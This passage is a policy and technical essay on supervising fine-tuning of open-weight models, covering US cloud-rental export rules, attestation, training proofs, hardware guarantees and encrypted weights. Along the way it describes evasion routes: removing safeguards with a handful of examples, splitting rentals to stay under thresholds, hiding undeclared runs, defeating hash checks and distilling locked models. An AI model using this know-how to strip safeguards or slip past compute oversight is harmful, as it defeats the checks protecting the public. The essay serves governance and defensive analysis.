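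A provider also cannot slow the modifier down by limiting computing speed. To stretch a 29-hour job to three years, it would have to restrict the customer to about 1/900 of one H100.

Seferis and Fist list the cheap removal of safeguards from open-weight models as a case where their approach fails. Ideally, they write, removing them should cost about as much as training the model. They treat this mainly as a problem for future models, because they consider current ones "arguably safe" even without safeguards. That was more plausible when they wrote it in 2024 than it is now, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

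A government could lower the threshold to zero and require everyone who rents an AI chip to prove who they are. Banks check the identity of everyone who opens an account, and use the $10,000 threshold only to decide which transactions to report. Such a rule could help investigators after a harmful run, but would not prevent one. If the police suspected someone of making a dangerous derivative, a provider could confirm that this person had rented eight chips on a certain afternoon. Identifying a suspect from the derivative alone would be much harder, because a file of weights doesn't normally show which company's chips produced it. Checking every customer would also make the scheme much more expensive. Egan and Heim expected its costs to be low because it would cover only a handful of customers.

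Provider checks are more useful for further training that needs more computing power, such as the work that made GLM-5.3 so much better at hacking than its predecessor. Someone who wanted to make a similar improvement to an open model might have to rent enough chips for long enough to stand out, at least if the limits were lower than those for frontier training.

### US rules on rented chips

For most of this period, US law restricted shipping advanced chips but not renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside those controls, and repeated this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final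 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for American cloud companies, but it never finalized the rule. The companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Only the reporting duty depended on the size of the training run, so the identity checks would have covered a foreigner renting eight chips for an afternoon, but not an American doing the same.

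Congress has also worked on the gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the government control remote access to chips as it controls their export. The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 relies on voluntary reporting, which is unlikely to reveal much about providers that prefer not to know what their customers are doing.

Also in January 2026, BIS included a KYC condition in a rule on licences for exporting advanced chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires the company that receives the chips to have "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The checks on remote users therefore fall to the buyer, which is not independent and which US officials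 can't easily inspect. The rule also requires a third party, a qualified laboratory, to confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the US, but the laboratory has no part in checking what anyone later runs on the chips.

The most important change came in November 2026. BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment on it. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on chips by using data centres in third countries. (Under an executive order, the US government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

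The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. The rule obliges data centres to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

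BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The public can comment until 19 January.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

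989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Reaching the threshold takes only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which are more than twice as fast as the H100. A server with eight H100s has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 127,000, or 1% of the threshold.

TPP measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much they use in total. A cluster just below the threshold could finish the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning run in a little over two minutes. In eight months, it could train the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. This rule would not catch a customer who kept renting the same chips. Egan and Heim's proposal eventually would, because it adds up the computation over time.

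How to add up the TPP is less clear. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources over a common network and work as a unified whole. The firm refers to computing power for "companies", in the plural, while Wiley and parts of the rule's text refer to "an entity". If the count is per customer, a Chinese modifier who rents one server would be far below the threshold. If the count covers all such customers together, 95 of them with one server each would bring a data centre to the threshold, and the operator would need to know who each of them was. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on both the threshold and how the TPP is added up.

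Under either reading, companies seem able to avoid the threshold by splitting their rentals between providers, which is known as structuring. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Each data centre would have to investigate its own customers but might not learn about the other two rentals.

For supervising fine-tuning, the larger problem is that the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters. It was not written to catch dangerous derivatives, and a German or American company can rent as many chips as it likes to make one. The rule may be useful mainly because data centres that want to serve foreign customers on a large scale now have to find out who really owns those customers. A future rule on fine-tuning could build on the resulting records.

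### Privacy and trade secrets

Businesses put some of their most valuable information on rented machines, and many would object if the provider examined it for the government. Egan and Heim expect a strong backlash from industry if a scheme seriously affects privacy, and compare it to the 2016 dispute in which Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a phone. They propose using only what the provider already knows from orders and bills, such as the type of chips, how they are connected and how long the customer has them, so the provider wouldn't need to see any code or data.

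These checks suit a scheme based on the size of a training run, but they do little about small fine-tuning runs. To judge a small run, a supervisor has to see the training data or test the resulting model. Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers may struggle to verify what a customer says the chips are for. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which makes it impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Banks, hospitals and others with sensitive records have good reasons to want this, so banning it would hurt many honest customers.

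Even the billing data can be sensitive. A competitor might be able to work out from the dates and size of a large order when a company is training its next model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips but also develop AI models, so their customers include their rivals. Providers have to share information to notice a job split between them, and a customer has much less reason to accept other providers knowing about its orders than its own provider, which has to know. US competition law may also restrict such sharing, and Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

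Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, and someone would have to be able to match it to a name when an inspection is due. An independent body could keep that list, so that no provider would see another's customers and the government would receive names only in suspicious cases. The system would still depend on accurate identity checks, since a modifier who sets up three shell companies would get three identifiers. US financial regulators have had trouble with shell companies for years.

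### Fine-tuning outside the large clouds

All these proposals assume there are few companies to watch. This is realistic for frontier training, but far more companies can supply eight chips than can supply ten thousand. They include small cloud companies and marketplaces where people rent out their spare gaming cards. A threshold that applies only to the largest providers would leave out the suppliers that someone trying to modify a model unnoticed would choose.

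Nobody can say with confidence how much fine-tuning takes place outside the large clouds. The share is probably large for small models and much smaller for the largest ones.

Egan and Heim consider extending their scheme to companies that use their own chips. These companies would have to monitor themselves and keep records. Egan and Heim have in mind companies with enough chips to cross the threshold, such as large technology firms, so a hospital with eight chips or a person with a gaming card at home would still be exempt.

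## Proving which training was run

A company's records of its own training help a supervisor only if the supervisor can check them. The supervisor could repeat the run on the company's data, but that would double the computing bill, and a hospital, for example, can't simply hand over its patient notes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for a modifier to prove which model it started from, what data it used and what model resulted, without revealing the data.

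Most of these methods rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A modifier can therefore publish the hash of a dataset without revealing the contents. If it later tries to pass off another dataset as the same one, the hashes won't match.

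### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party which software it is running. An ordinary computer can't do this convincingly, because its owner can program it to report anything. The method therefore needs a secret key that even the owner can't get at. Chip makers protect such keys with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor whose contents the owner should be unable to read or alter. TDX, one of Intel's TEEs, seals a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

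Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use attestation on TDX, which works like this:

1. The processor holds a private signing key that outside software can't read. Anyone with the matching public key can check its signatures.
2. When the owner starts a sealed virtual machine, the processor hashes the software that the owner has loaded into it. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The owner is free to load a doctored program, but its measurement will be different.
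3. The sealed machine requests a report. The report contains the measurement, a random number that the verifier sent beforehand, and anything else the software adds, such as hashes of the files it has used. A small sealed program called the quoting enclave confirms that the report came from the same processor, and signs it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and makes sure that the random number is its own, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then compares the measurement with that of a program it has already inspected.

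If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine processor loaded an approved program. The verifier still has to trust that Intel designed the processor properly and protected the keys. Researchers with physical access have also broken current sealed hardware, which matters because the modifier may own the machine. Someone who rents a machine doesn't normally have that access, so attestation is more convincing for rented chips than for a server in the modifier's own building.

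### Attesting a fine-tuning run

Knowing which program ran doesn't reveal what data went into it. To address this, an earlier system, Laminator, hashed the inputs and outputs of a training run inside the sealed environment and added those hashes to the signed report. But Laminator ran only on the main processor, without a GPU, and handled only classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

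PAL\*M extends the idea to large language models. Its sealed virtual machine controls an Nvidia H100 GPU, which has its own confidential mode and produces a second signed report about its firmware and settings. The GPU and the virtual machine exchange keys at the start, so the owner can't tamper with the traffic between them or secretly substitute another GPU.

For a fine-tuning run, the signed report includes hashes of the base model, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the training settings, the dataset and the finished derivative. If the base model is public, the supervisor can compute its hash independently. The supervisor can also check that a derivative the modifier later publishes is the one in the report, and never has to see the dataset.

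Hashing the dataset takes some care. Training programs usually leave a large dataset on disk and read its records in random order. The owner controls the disk, so they could present a harmless dataset for hashing and then swap in another for the training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for every reading order, so the system multiplies the hashes together instead:

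H = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q

Here h turns a record and its position in the dataset into a number, q is a 2,048-bit prime, and "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. A product is the same in any order, so the records can be read in random order without changing H. If the owner supplies the wrong record for a position, H changes.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models with LoRA on about 52,000 instructions and answers. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, took about four and a half hours on one H100. Producing the proof added 31 seconds when the program loaded the whole dataset into sealed memory, and just under four minutes when it read the records from disk. Across the three models, it added between 0.1% and 2.3% to the training time. The baseline machine was already running TDX, so these figures exclude any slowdown from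 the sealed mode itself.

With the same approach, a modifier can prove that a known program computed certain statistics from the dataset, or that the derivative got a certain score on a certain test. Proving another kind of statement takes only another short program. A supervisor could therefore supply a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to find hazardous biology texts, have a hospital run it over the data inside the sealed machine, and receive only the number of flagged documents. Chantasantitam and colleagues did not try such a filter. In their tests, computing statistics or preparing a dataset took 60% to 74% longer with a proof when the data stayed on disk, but a modifier would have to do this only once per dataset.

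This would answer much of the privacy objection to letting a supervisor look at customers' data. The main limitation is model size, because the weights have to fit into the GPU's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave multi-machine proofs to future work, so the system can't yet cover the largest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, which don't fit on one server.

### Recording a run and checking parts of it

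Another way to deal with large models is to train on ordinary chips, keep a detailed record, and check parts of it afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that does this. It was designed for a different problem, in which a customer pays a host to fine-tune a model, can't see the weights, and wants to know whether the host did the work.

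A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and training repeats this for thousands of steps. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering, for example, four neighbouring layers for eight steps. The host saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, saves the weights at intervals, and sends the customer hashes of these records during the run. The customer later picks some blocks, and a sealed program on the host's machine repeats their calculations and compares the results with the record. Neighbouring blocks share a boundary, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct.

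The host has to commit to the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. The sealed program needs to hold only one block at a time, so a small TEE is enough. Jin and colleagues used one with 16 gigabytes of memory. When they trained an entire image model inside the TEE, it took about 31 times as long as on a GPU, and their language models didn't fit.

The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-14B, with about 14 billion parameters. Recording made its full fine-tuning 14% to 32% slower, depending on block size, and LoRA fine-tuning 14% to 15% slower. Checking one block took 25 to 84 seconds. With LoRA, 2,048 training examples produced about 160 gigabytes of records, so 50,000 examples would produce nearly 4 terabytes if storage grows in proportion. The host can delete the records after the audit. It can also keep only the hashes and repeat the whole run if the customer asks for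 a check, which doubles the computation needed for training.

Two machines rarely get exactly the same result, because they round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to allow small differences. In an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning, the trainer saved the model at intervals and the verifier repeated some of the steps. *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, recounts how other researchers, and then the scheme's own inventors, found attacks that exploit this allowance. Jin and colleagues looked for such attacks on AFTUNE's training records. The smallest changes to the weights that planted a hidden trigger were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. This is encouraging, although an outsider trying to break the system might find an attack its designers missed.

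In supervision, the supervisor would take the customer's role and the modifier would take the host's. If the modifier agreed to show the supervisor the weights and data for the sampled steps, the supervisor could repeat those steps on its own machines, without sealed hardware.

### How many steps to check

If a share f of the steps in a run is false and the supervisor checks k steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

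1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

The formula for testing a random sample of derivatives also applies to training steps. With f = 1%, 300 checks again give a 95% chance of detection, but with f = 0.01% they give only a 3% chance.

This formula mostly works in customers' favor, because a host that cheats to save money has to skip a lot of work, which makes f large. Jin and colleagues give the example of a host that falsifies a tenth of the blocks. Ten checks would catch it 65% of the time.

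A supervisor has a harder job, because a dangerous modifier may do all the training it declared and add a little more. The ten examples that undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards would fit into a single batch of 16, the batch size Jin and colleagues used, so a few false steps might be enough to do similar damage. If one step in a run of 10,000 is false, checking k different steps finds it with a probability of k/10,000, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 9,500 steps.

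The supervisor can do better by choosing what to check. To catch smuggled training examples, Jin and colleagues suggest checking only the lowest block of layers, where the data comes in, but at every step. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that would be one four-layer block in eight. With LoRA, checking four layers over eight steps took 34 seconds, so checking a 10,000-step run would take about 12 hours, which is quite practical, and several machines could share the work. This check shows that the declared data went in at each step, but it would probably miss a modifier who changed the weights of the higher layers directly. To catch that, the supervisor would still need random checks, which are weak against small changes.

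### Planted examples

Zhang and colleagues' own method is much simpler. It needs no sealed hardware and hardly any help from the host. Before handing over the dataset, the customer adds altered copies of a few examples, about 0.5% of the total. Each copy has a trigger phrase at the end of the question and an unusual "signature" phrase at the start of the answer. A model trained on these copies learns to begin its answer with the signature whenever it sees the trigger. The customer then sends the finished model about ten questions with the trigger, and the test succeeds if at least a tenth of the answers contain the signature.

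Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability of passing the test by luck at around 10⁻⁴⁰. They ran it on open-weight models of up to 13 billion parameters and on GPT-4, whose weights they couldn't see. The test adds about 1% to the host's work. A pass gives the customer good evidence that the host trained on their data, but a fail doesn't prove that the host did no training. Jin and colleagues object that the method catches only hosts that skip the fine-tuning altogether.

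A supervisor could give a modifier some planted examples and later look for their signature in the derivative model. Finding it would show that the modifier had trained on those examples, but the modifier could have trained on anything else alongside them, so the method would be of little use to a supervisor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The modifier can produce one on ordinary hardware. The supervisor needs to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, so physical access to the chips doesn't help a modifier who wants to cheat.

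Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the modifier states that A × B = C, where each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. With a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r and checks that

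A × (B × r) = C × r,

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems for AI use related shortcuts and add cryptography to hide the tables.

These shortcuts need exact arithmetic, but GPUs round intermediate results, so their totals vary slightly with the order in which they add numbers. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove a close approximation of the training that the GPU did. Producing the proof is also slow. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needed 15 minutes for each training step of a model with only about 10 million parameters.

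Training with LoRA is easier to prove because the proof has to cover changes only to the small adapter. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the first zero-knowledge system for proving LoRA fine-tuning. The system proves that the fine-tuning run processed the data correctly, calculated the adjustments correctly and applied them, without revealing the weights or the data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Proving one step at that size takes about 250 seconds on an A100, the H100's predecessor, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take one A100 about 29 days.

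Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report far better figures. The modifier first publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the training settings, then proves each step separately and combines the proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes. A laptop can check this file in less than a fifth of a second. On a server with four large GPUs, proving a step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the adapter, so 10,000 steps with the smaller adapter would take about 47 hours. The paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, so these times are hard to interpret. A small model would explain much of the difference from Liao and colleagues' system.

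Akgül and colleagues also let an auditor confirm, without seeing the training data, that it stayed within set limits, such as no more than 5% medical examples. This is close to what a supervisor wants, but the limits depend on a label attached to each example, and the proof shows only that the modifier counted the labels correctly. A modifier who labelled a text on pathogens as "general" would still pass the audit. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to check the labels, or the proof would have to include a classifier run on the text itself.

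### A design for very large runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for proving the original training of the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs at that scale had been estimated to cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, so they propose proving only a random sample of the calculations.

Before the run, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During the run, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step. Separate devices on the cables between the servers also hash the traffic, which makes it hard for the developer to invent records of a run that never took place. An auditor then picks a step, a result within it and some random entries of that result. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof for only those entries. If the auditor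 picks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of all entries in the result is about 10⁻²⁰.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a run costing $100 million. Nearly all of the added cost comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can reproduce a training step exactly. They measured that part at 1.6% to 8.2% on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. Proving a single operation would cost about $12, and proving a whole step about $14,000.

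Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working version is about three years away and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the training stage that calculates how to adjust the weights, in the GPU's own rounded arithmetic. Nobody has yet done this, even for a model with a million parameters.

The design also doesn't fit most fine-tuning. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters on each token. When a run fits on one server, the devices have no traffic between servers to record. The design could still give a supervisor of fine-tuning a reliable account of the base model, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the root of trust for every model derived from it.

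### Faithful records of unsafe models

A faithful record of training doesn't show that the resulting model is safe. In their fine-tuning test, Chantasantitam and colleagues used a cleaned-up version of Alpaca, a harmless dataset that weakened safeguards when Qi and colleagues used it. Nobody measured whether the attested models also lost safeguards, but the proof would have been equally valid if they had.

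A supervisor would therefore want proof of a test as well. PAL\*M can link a score to a particular model and set of questions, and doing so made a standard multiple-choice test 1% to 13% slower. A modifier that serves the derivative to the public can also prove that its answers come from the tested model. With this proof, a session of 50 questions took 4% to 13% longer. Together, such proofs could cover a derivative from its base model to the answers its users receive, without the supervisor seeing the data or the weights. Their value would still depend on the test, because a proven score could be meaningless if the supervisor let the modifier see the questions in advance.

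### Undeclared runs

These methods can show that a declared run happened as stated, but they can't rule out undeclared runs. For example, a modifier could fine-tune a model on a server in sealed mode and send the supervisor a valid proof of that run. The modifier could then switch off sealed mode and use a second, undeclared run on the same server to remove the model's safeguards.

The cable devices in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design come closest to closing this gap. Servers that train a model together exchange data at every step, so a developer who trained for longer than it declared would produce extra traffic. But this works only for runs that span several servers, in data centres where the devices are installed.

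A supervisor could also ask a data centre to account for every hour of each chip's use. That might reveal a hidden run that lasted for weeks, but it would be very unlikely to reveal the removal of safeguards, which might take about a second. It would also reveal nothing about chips the supervisor didn't know existed. Unless the chips themselves block unapproved training, anyone modifying a model can choose not to declare a run.

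Proofs of training are most useful where someone rejects models that lack them. A hospital buying a fine-tuned model could require proof of how it was trained, and a model hub could require the same before listing a derivative. Honest modifiers would then have a reason to produce proofs, and undeclared derivatives would be harder to sell or publish. This would not stop someone from making a dangerous model for their own use, because they don't need anyone else to accept it.

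## Chips and encrypted weights that need permission to run

Proofs of training depend on the people who modify a model declaring their training runs. Some researchers would remove that choice by building supervision into the equipment. One approach is a chip that can't do certain work without permission. Another is to encrypt the weights so that a model runs only where a supervisor has released the key.

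### A second processor beside the AI chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can sign statements about what the chip has done, as in remote attestation, and its built-in software can block jobs that break a set of rules.

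The owner of an ordinary server can switch off its sealed mode and train unobserved, but flexHEG has no such switch because everything has to pass through the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The circuit could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The circuit works independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

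The rules can change after the chip is sold. Depending on the configuration, the owner alone might set them, or several governments might have to sign each change. To keep owners from staying on old rules, the guarantee processor could require an update every three months, say, and block the chip until the update arrives.

Operating licences would work in much the same way. A supervisor would sign a digital licence that allows a chip to run certain kinds of job until a set date. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. The supervisor could refuse to renew the licence of someone making dangerous derivatives, without having to find the chips. But it would first have to discover that they were doing so, and copies of the derivatives would still run on other machines.

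Petrie and colleagues expect the physical security and the verification methods to take several years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofits, new firmware and a modified network card for use in the meantime. The network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. However, it could monitor little of a fine-tuning run that fits on that server, because most of the work would happen inside the server without passing through the card.

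### Gomes's three rules and the small run

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models pushes people towards places where nobody can watch them, and that governments should put safeguards into the hardware instead. Gomes proposes three rules to start with:

1. Every training run above a set amount of computation produces a signed record of how much computation it used and on which chips.
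2. The most capable models, roughly those at today's frontier, run only on attested machines to which they are bound, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips check in with an overseeing authority at regular intervals. A chip that misses a check-in loses some of its capabilities but doesn't shut down.

The first rule, the one aimed at training, would miss most of the fine-tuning that matters here. Gomes gives no figure for the threshold, saying only that it should be well below the frontier. Suppose it were 10²³ FLOP, which European Commission guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 2,400 times less. The modifier would have to use about 240 billion tokens before the chip recorded anything.

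Removing safeguards takes far less compute, since training on ten short examples takes about a second on an H100. A threshold low enough to cover this would mean recording practically every training job in the world, including students' homework. Gomes criticises European law for relying on thresholds when the most dangerous modifications need "negligible computational resources", but the same objection applies to this rule.

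Even a lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the record contains only amounts of computation and chip identifiers, which reveal no more about a run's purpose than a cloud company's bills do. The rule could still be useful for heavier training that adds new abilities, since those runs might be large enough to stand out.

The guarantee processor could instead look at the content of the job. It has access to the data, so in principle it could block any change to a listed model unless an approved program was making it. But it would have to recognise the model, and an owner can defeat a check of the file's hash by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the hash without changing the model's answers. Petrie and colleagues also concede that flexHEG can separate good uses from bad ones only where the computations differ. A search for security flaws, for example, looks the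 same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

They expect flexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive AI development, as other controls on computing power do. One of their baseline rules for small-scale use is a maximum cluster size, which would normally still allow fine-tuning on a single server. But they see a possible exception for models that never leave the system in readable form.

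### Publishing the weights in encrypted form

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A developer could let anyone download the encrypted weights and give the key to an independent supervisor. A hospital that wanted to use the model would send the supervisor an attestation report from its machine. If the report showed approved hardware running an approved program, the supervisor would send the key in a form that only that machine's sealed processor could unlock. The processor would then decrypt the weights in its protected memory and output only the model's answers.

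Petrie and colleagues describe the central part of this arrangement, in which a model can run only on particular devices with particular safeguards. The arrangement could be extended to fine-tuning. The hospital would give its patient notes to an approved training program inside the sealed machine. The program would screen the notes, train the model, test the derivative and encrypt it under a new key. The supervisor would release the key only if the test results were good enough. The patient notes would never leave the building. The program would also have to reject any adapter it hadn't tested.

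Chips and encrypted weights that need permission to run are the most promising of the hardware proposals for supervising fine-tuning because they apply to runs of any size. Fine-tuning the protected model requires the key whether the dataset is ten harmful examples or 100 million tokens. The supervisor learns of every run and which machine it is on, and can withhold the result.

The third party would still have to decide which derivatives are acceptable, using tests that may miss problems. A modifier could also avoid the permission requirement by distillation, which means asking the protected model many questions and training an ordinary open model on the answers. Distillation takes more work than fine-tuning the original and usually gives a weaker model, but it doesn't require a key to the original weights.

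### What researchers have built

Parts of this approach exist for small models. Gomes describes DistilLock, which keeps a company's model in a sealed environment on the user's device and lets the user train another model from it without seeing the weights. DistilLock disguises the model so that an ordinary GPU can do most of the heavy computation. Another system, TBNet, splits a model into a protected branch and an unprotected one, and needs up to 2.45 times less sealed memory than running the whole model in a sealed environment would. As Gomes describes them, neither system has a supervisor who approves changes.

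Gomes also cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced about 26 tokens per second on a processor with Intel's TDX. That is fast enough for a conversation, but GPUs in the same study were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors across several model sizes. Fine-tuning takes much more computation than a conversation, so a practical system needs sealed GPUs.

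Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model in a sealed H100 set-up that could also protect encrypted weights. But GLM-5.3 has 94 times as many parameters and needs several servers. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that sealed GPU systems did not yet support jobs using several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested its next generation would.

Gomes's second rule also requires a way to move a model between machines without leaving a usable copy behind. One system that Gomes cites, Keyfort, moved sealed programs in 0.7 seconds, but those programs held at most 16 kilobytes of data. GLM-5.3's weights take up about 90 million times as much. Their size may be less of a problem if they are sent encrypted, because only the key would then need the protected transfer.

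### Whether such a model is still open

Anyone could download the encrypted file, so a developer might still call the model open-weight. Gomes treats openness as a matter of distribution and argues that an open model can operate under verifiable constraints. But Gomes also says the point of open weights is to let people run, fine-tune and deploy a model locally "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider", which they could not do if the model needed a supervisor's key.

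Encrypted weights that need permission to run would keep some of the benefits of open release. A bank could use the model without sending its records to another company, and several hosts could compete to offer it. Researchers would lose more. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on how models function internally, and on making them safer, requires direct access to the parameters. A supervisor could let researchers run approved experiments inside sealed machines, but someone with an unusual idea would have to get it approved first. Users would also lose the assurance that their model will keep working if the developer or the supervisor closes down.

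Such a model is more accurately described as a closed model that runs on the customer's premises. Releasing one is more open than offering only a service but less open than publishing ordinary weights. If a developer chooses it instead of publishing ordinary weights, rivals who do publish them will have an advantage with customers.

### If one decrypted copy escapes

Breaking open a flexHEG chip removes the rules from that chip only, but if an attacker extracts a model's weights from a single chip, everyone could get the model, and the supervisor can't take it back.

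As with a gated download, the risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. If 10,000 machines hold the key and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. The real risk could be higher, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one chip can use it on every chip of that type. Many owners would also have physical access to their machines, which has helped researchers break sealed hardware before. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent such attacks, but it has to withstand every attacker for as long as the model remains dangerous.

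Even a temporary lock has some value. A year's delay would give defenders time to fix security flaws that the model could find, and by then other open models might have similar abilities. The supervisor could also give each machine a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source. This would help to punish whoever leaked it, but it wouldn't recover the weights. A developer should therefore release encrypted weights only if it could tolerate their eventual leak. Neither method helps with unencrypted models that people have already downloaded.

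### Old chips and offline machines

Chips already in use lack guarantee processors and will keep working for years. Gomes replies that rules can begin with new products, as they did when governments phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The share of ungoverned chips would then shrink as owners replaced their equipment.

This reply is much better for large training runs than for fine-tuning. Removing most leaded petrol removed most of the harm because each litre did only a little damage, whereas a single old server can make a dangerous derivative that thousands of people then copy. If 99% of a million chips had guarantee processors, the remaining 10,000 could still fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Each server could complete about six of the 70-billion-parameter runs a day, for a total of about 7,500. Encrypted weights avoid this problem because the supervisor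 wouldn't release keys to old chips, but then the owners of those chips couldn't use the model.

Some machines, such as those in military or industrial systems, are never connected to the internet. Gomes suggests giving them licences that they can check locally and that someone renews in person. The machines can then work unobserved until the licence expires. During a 90-day licence, one H100 could complete 74 of the same fine-tuning runs. A shorter licence leaves less time for misuse but causes more trouble for honest owners, particularly if a hospital's renewal arrives late.

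### Who would hold the keys

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a government that wanted to change the hardware would need very few firms to cooperate. Gomes thinks getting this cooperation is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. The same concentration makes everyone else dependent on those firms. Petrie and colleagues write that a country able to make its own chips can leave the arrangement by making chips without guarantee processors.

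Whoever controls the keys could use them for other purposes. Gomes cites warnings that governments might monitor legitimate research, favour certain companies or shut down computing they found inconvenient. Even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that another government could switch off.

One protection is to divide control, for example by requiring signatures from any three of five bodies, so that no government or company can issue an instruction alone. Gomes compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person. But any three bodies could also block an instruction by refusing to sign, so a political dispute might delay a hospital's fine-tuning. Gomes would add public logs of every decision, rules that lapse unless renewed, a formal role for civil society groups, and an international body to oversee the whole system.

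Petrie and colleagues propose a milder version in which chips only verify claims and do not enforce rules. This gives governments no new power to switch anything off, but it also cannot stop someone who refuses supervision from modifying a model.

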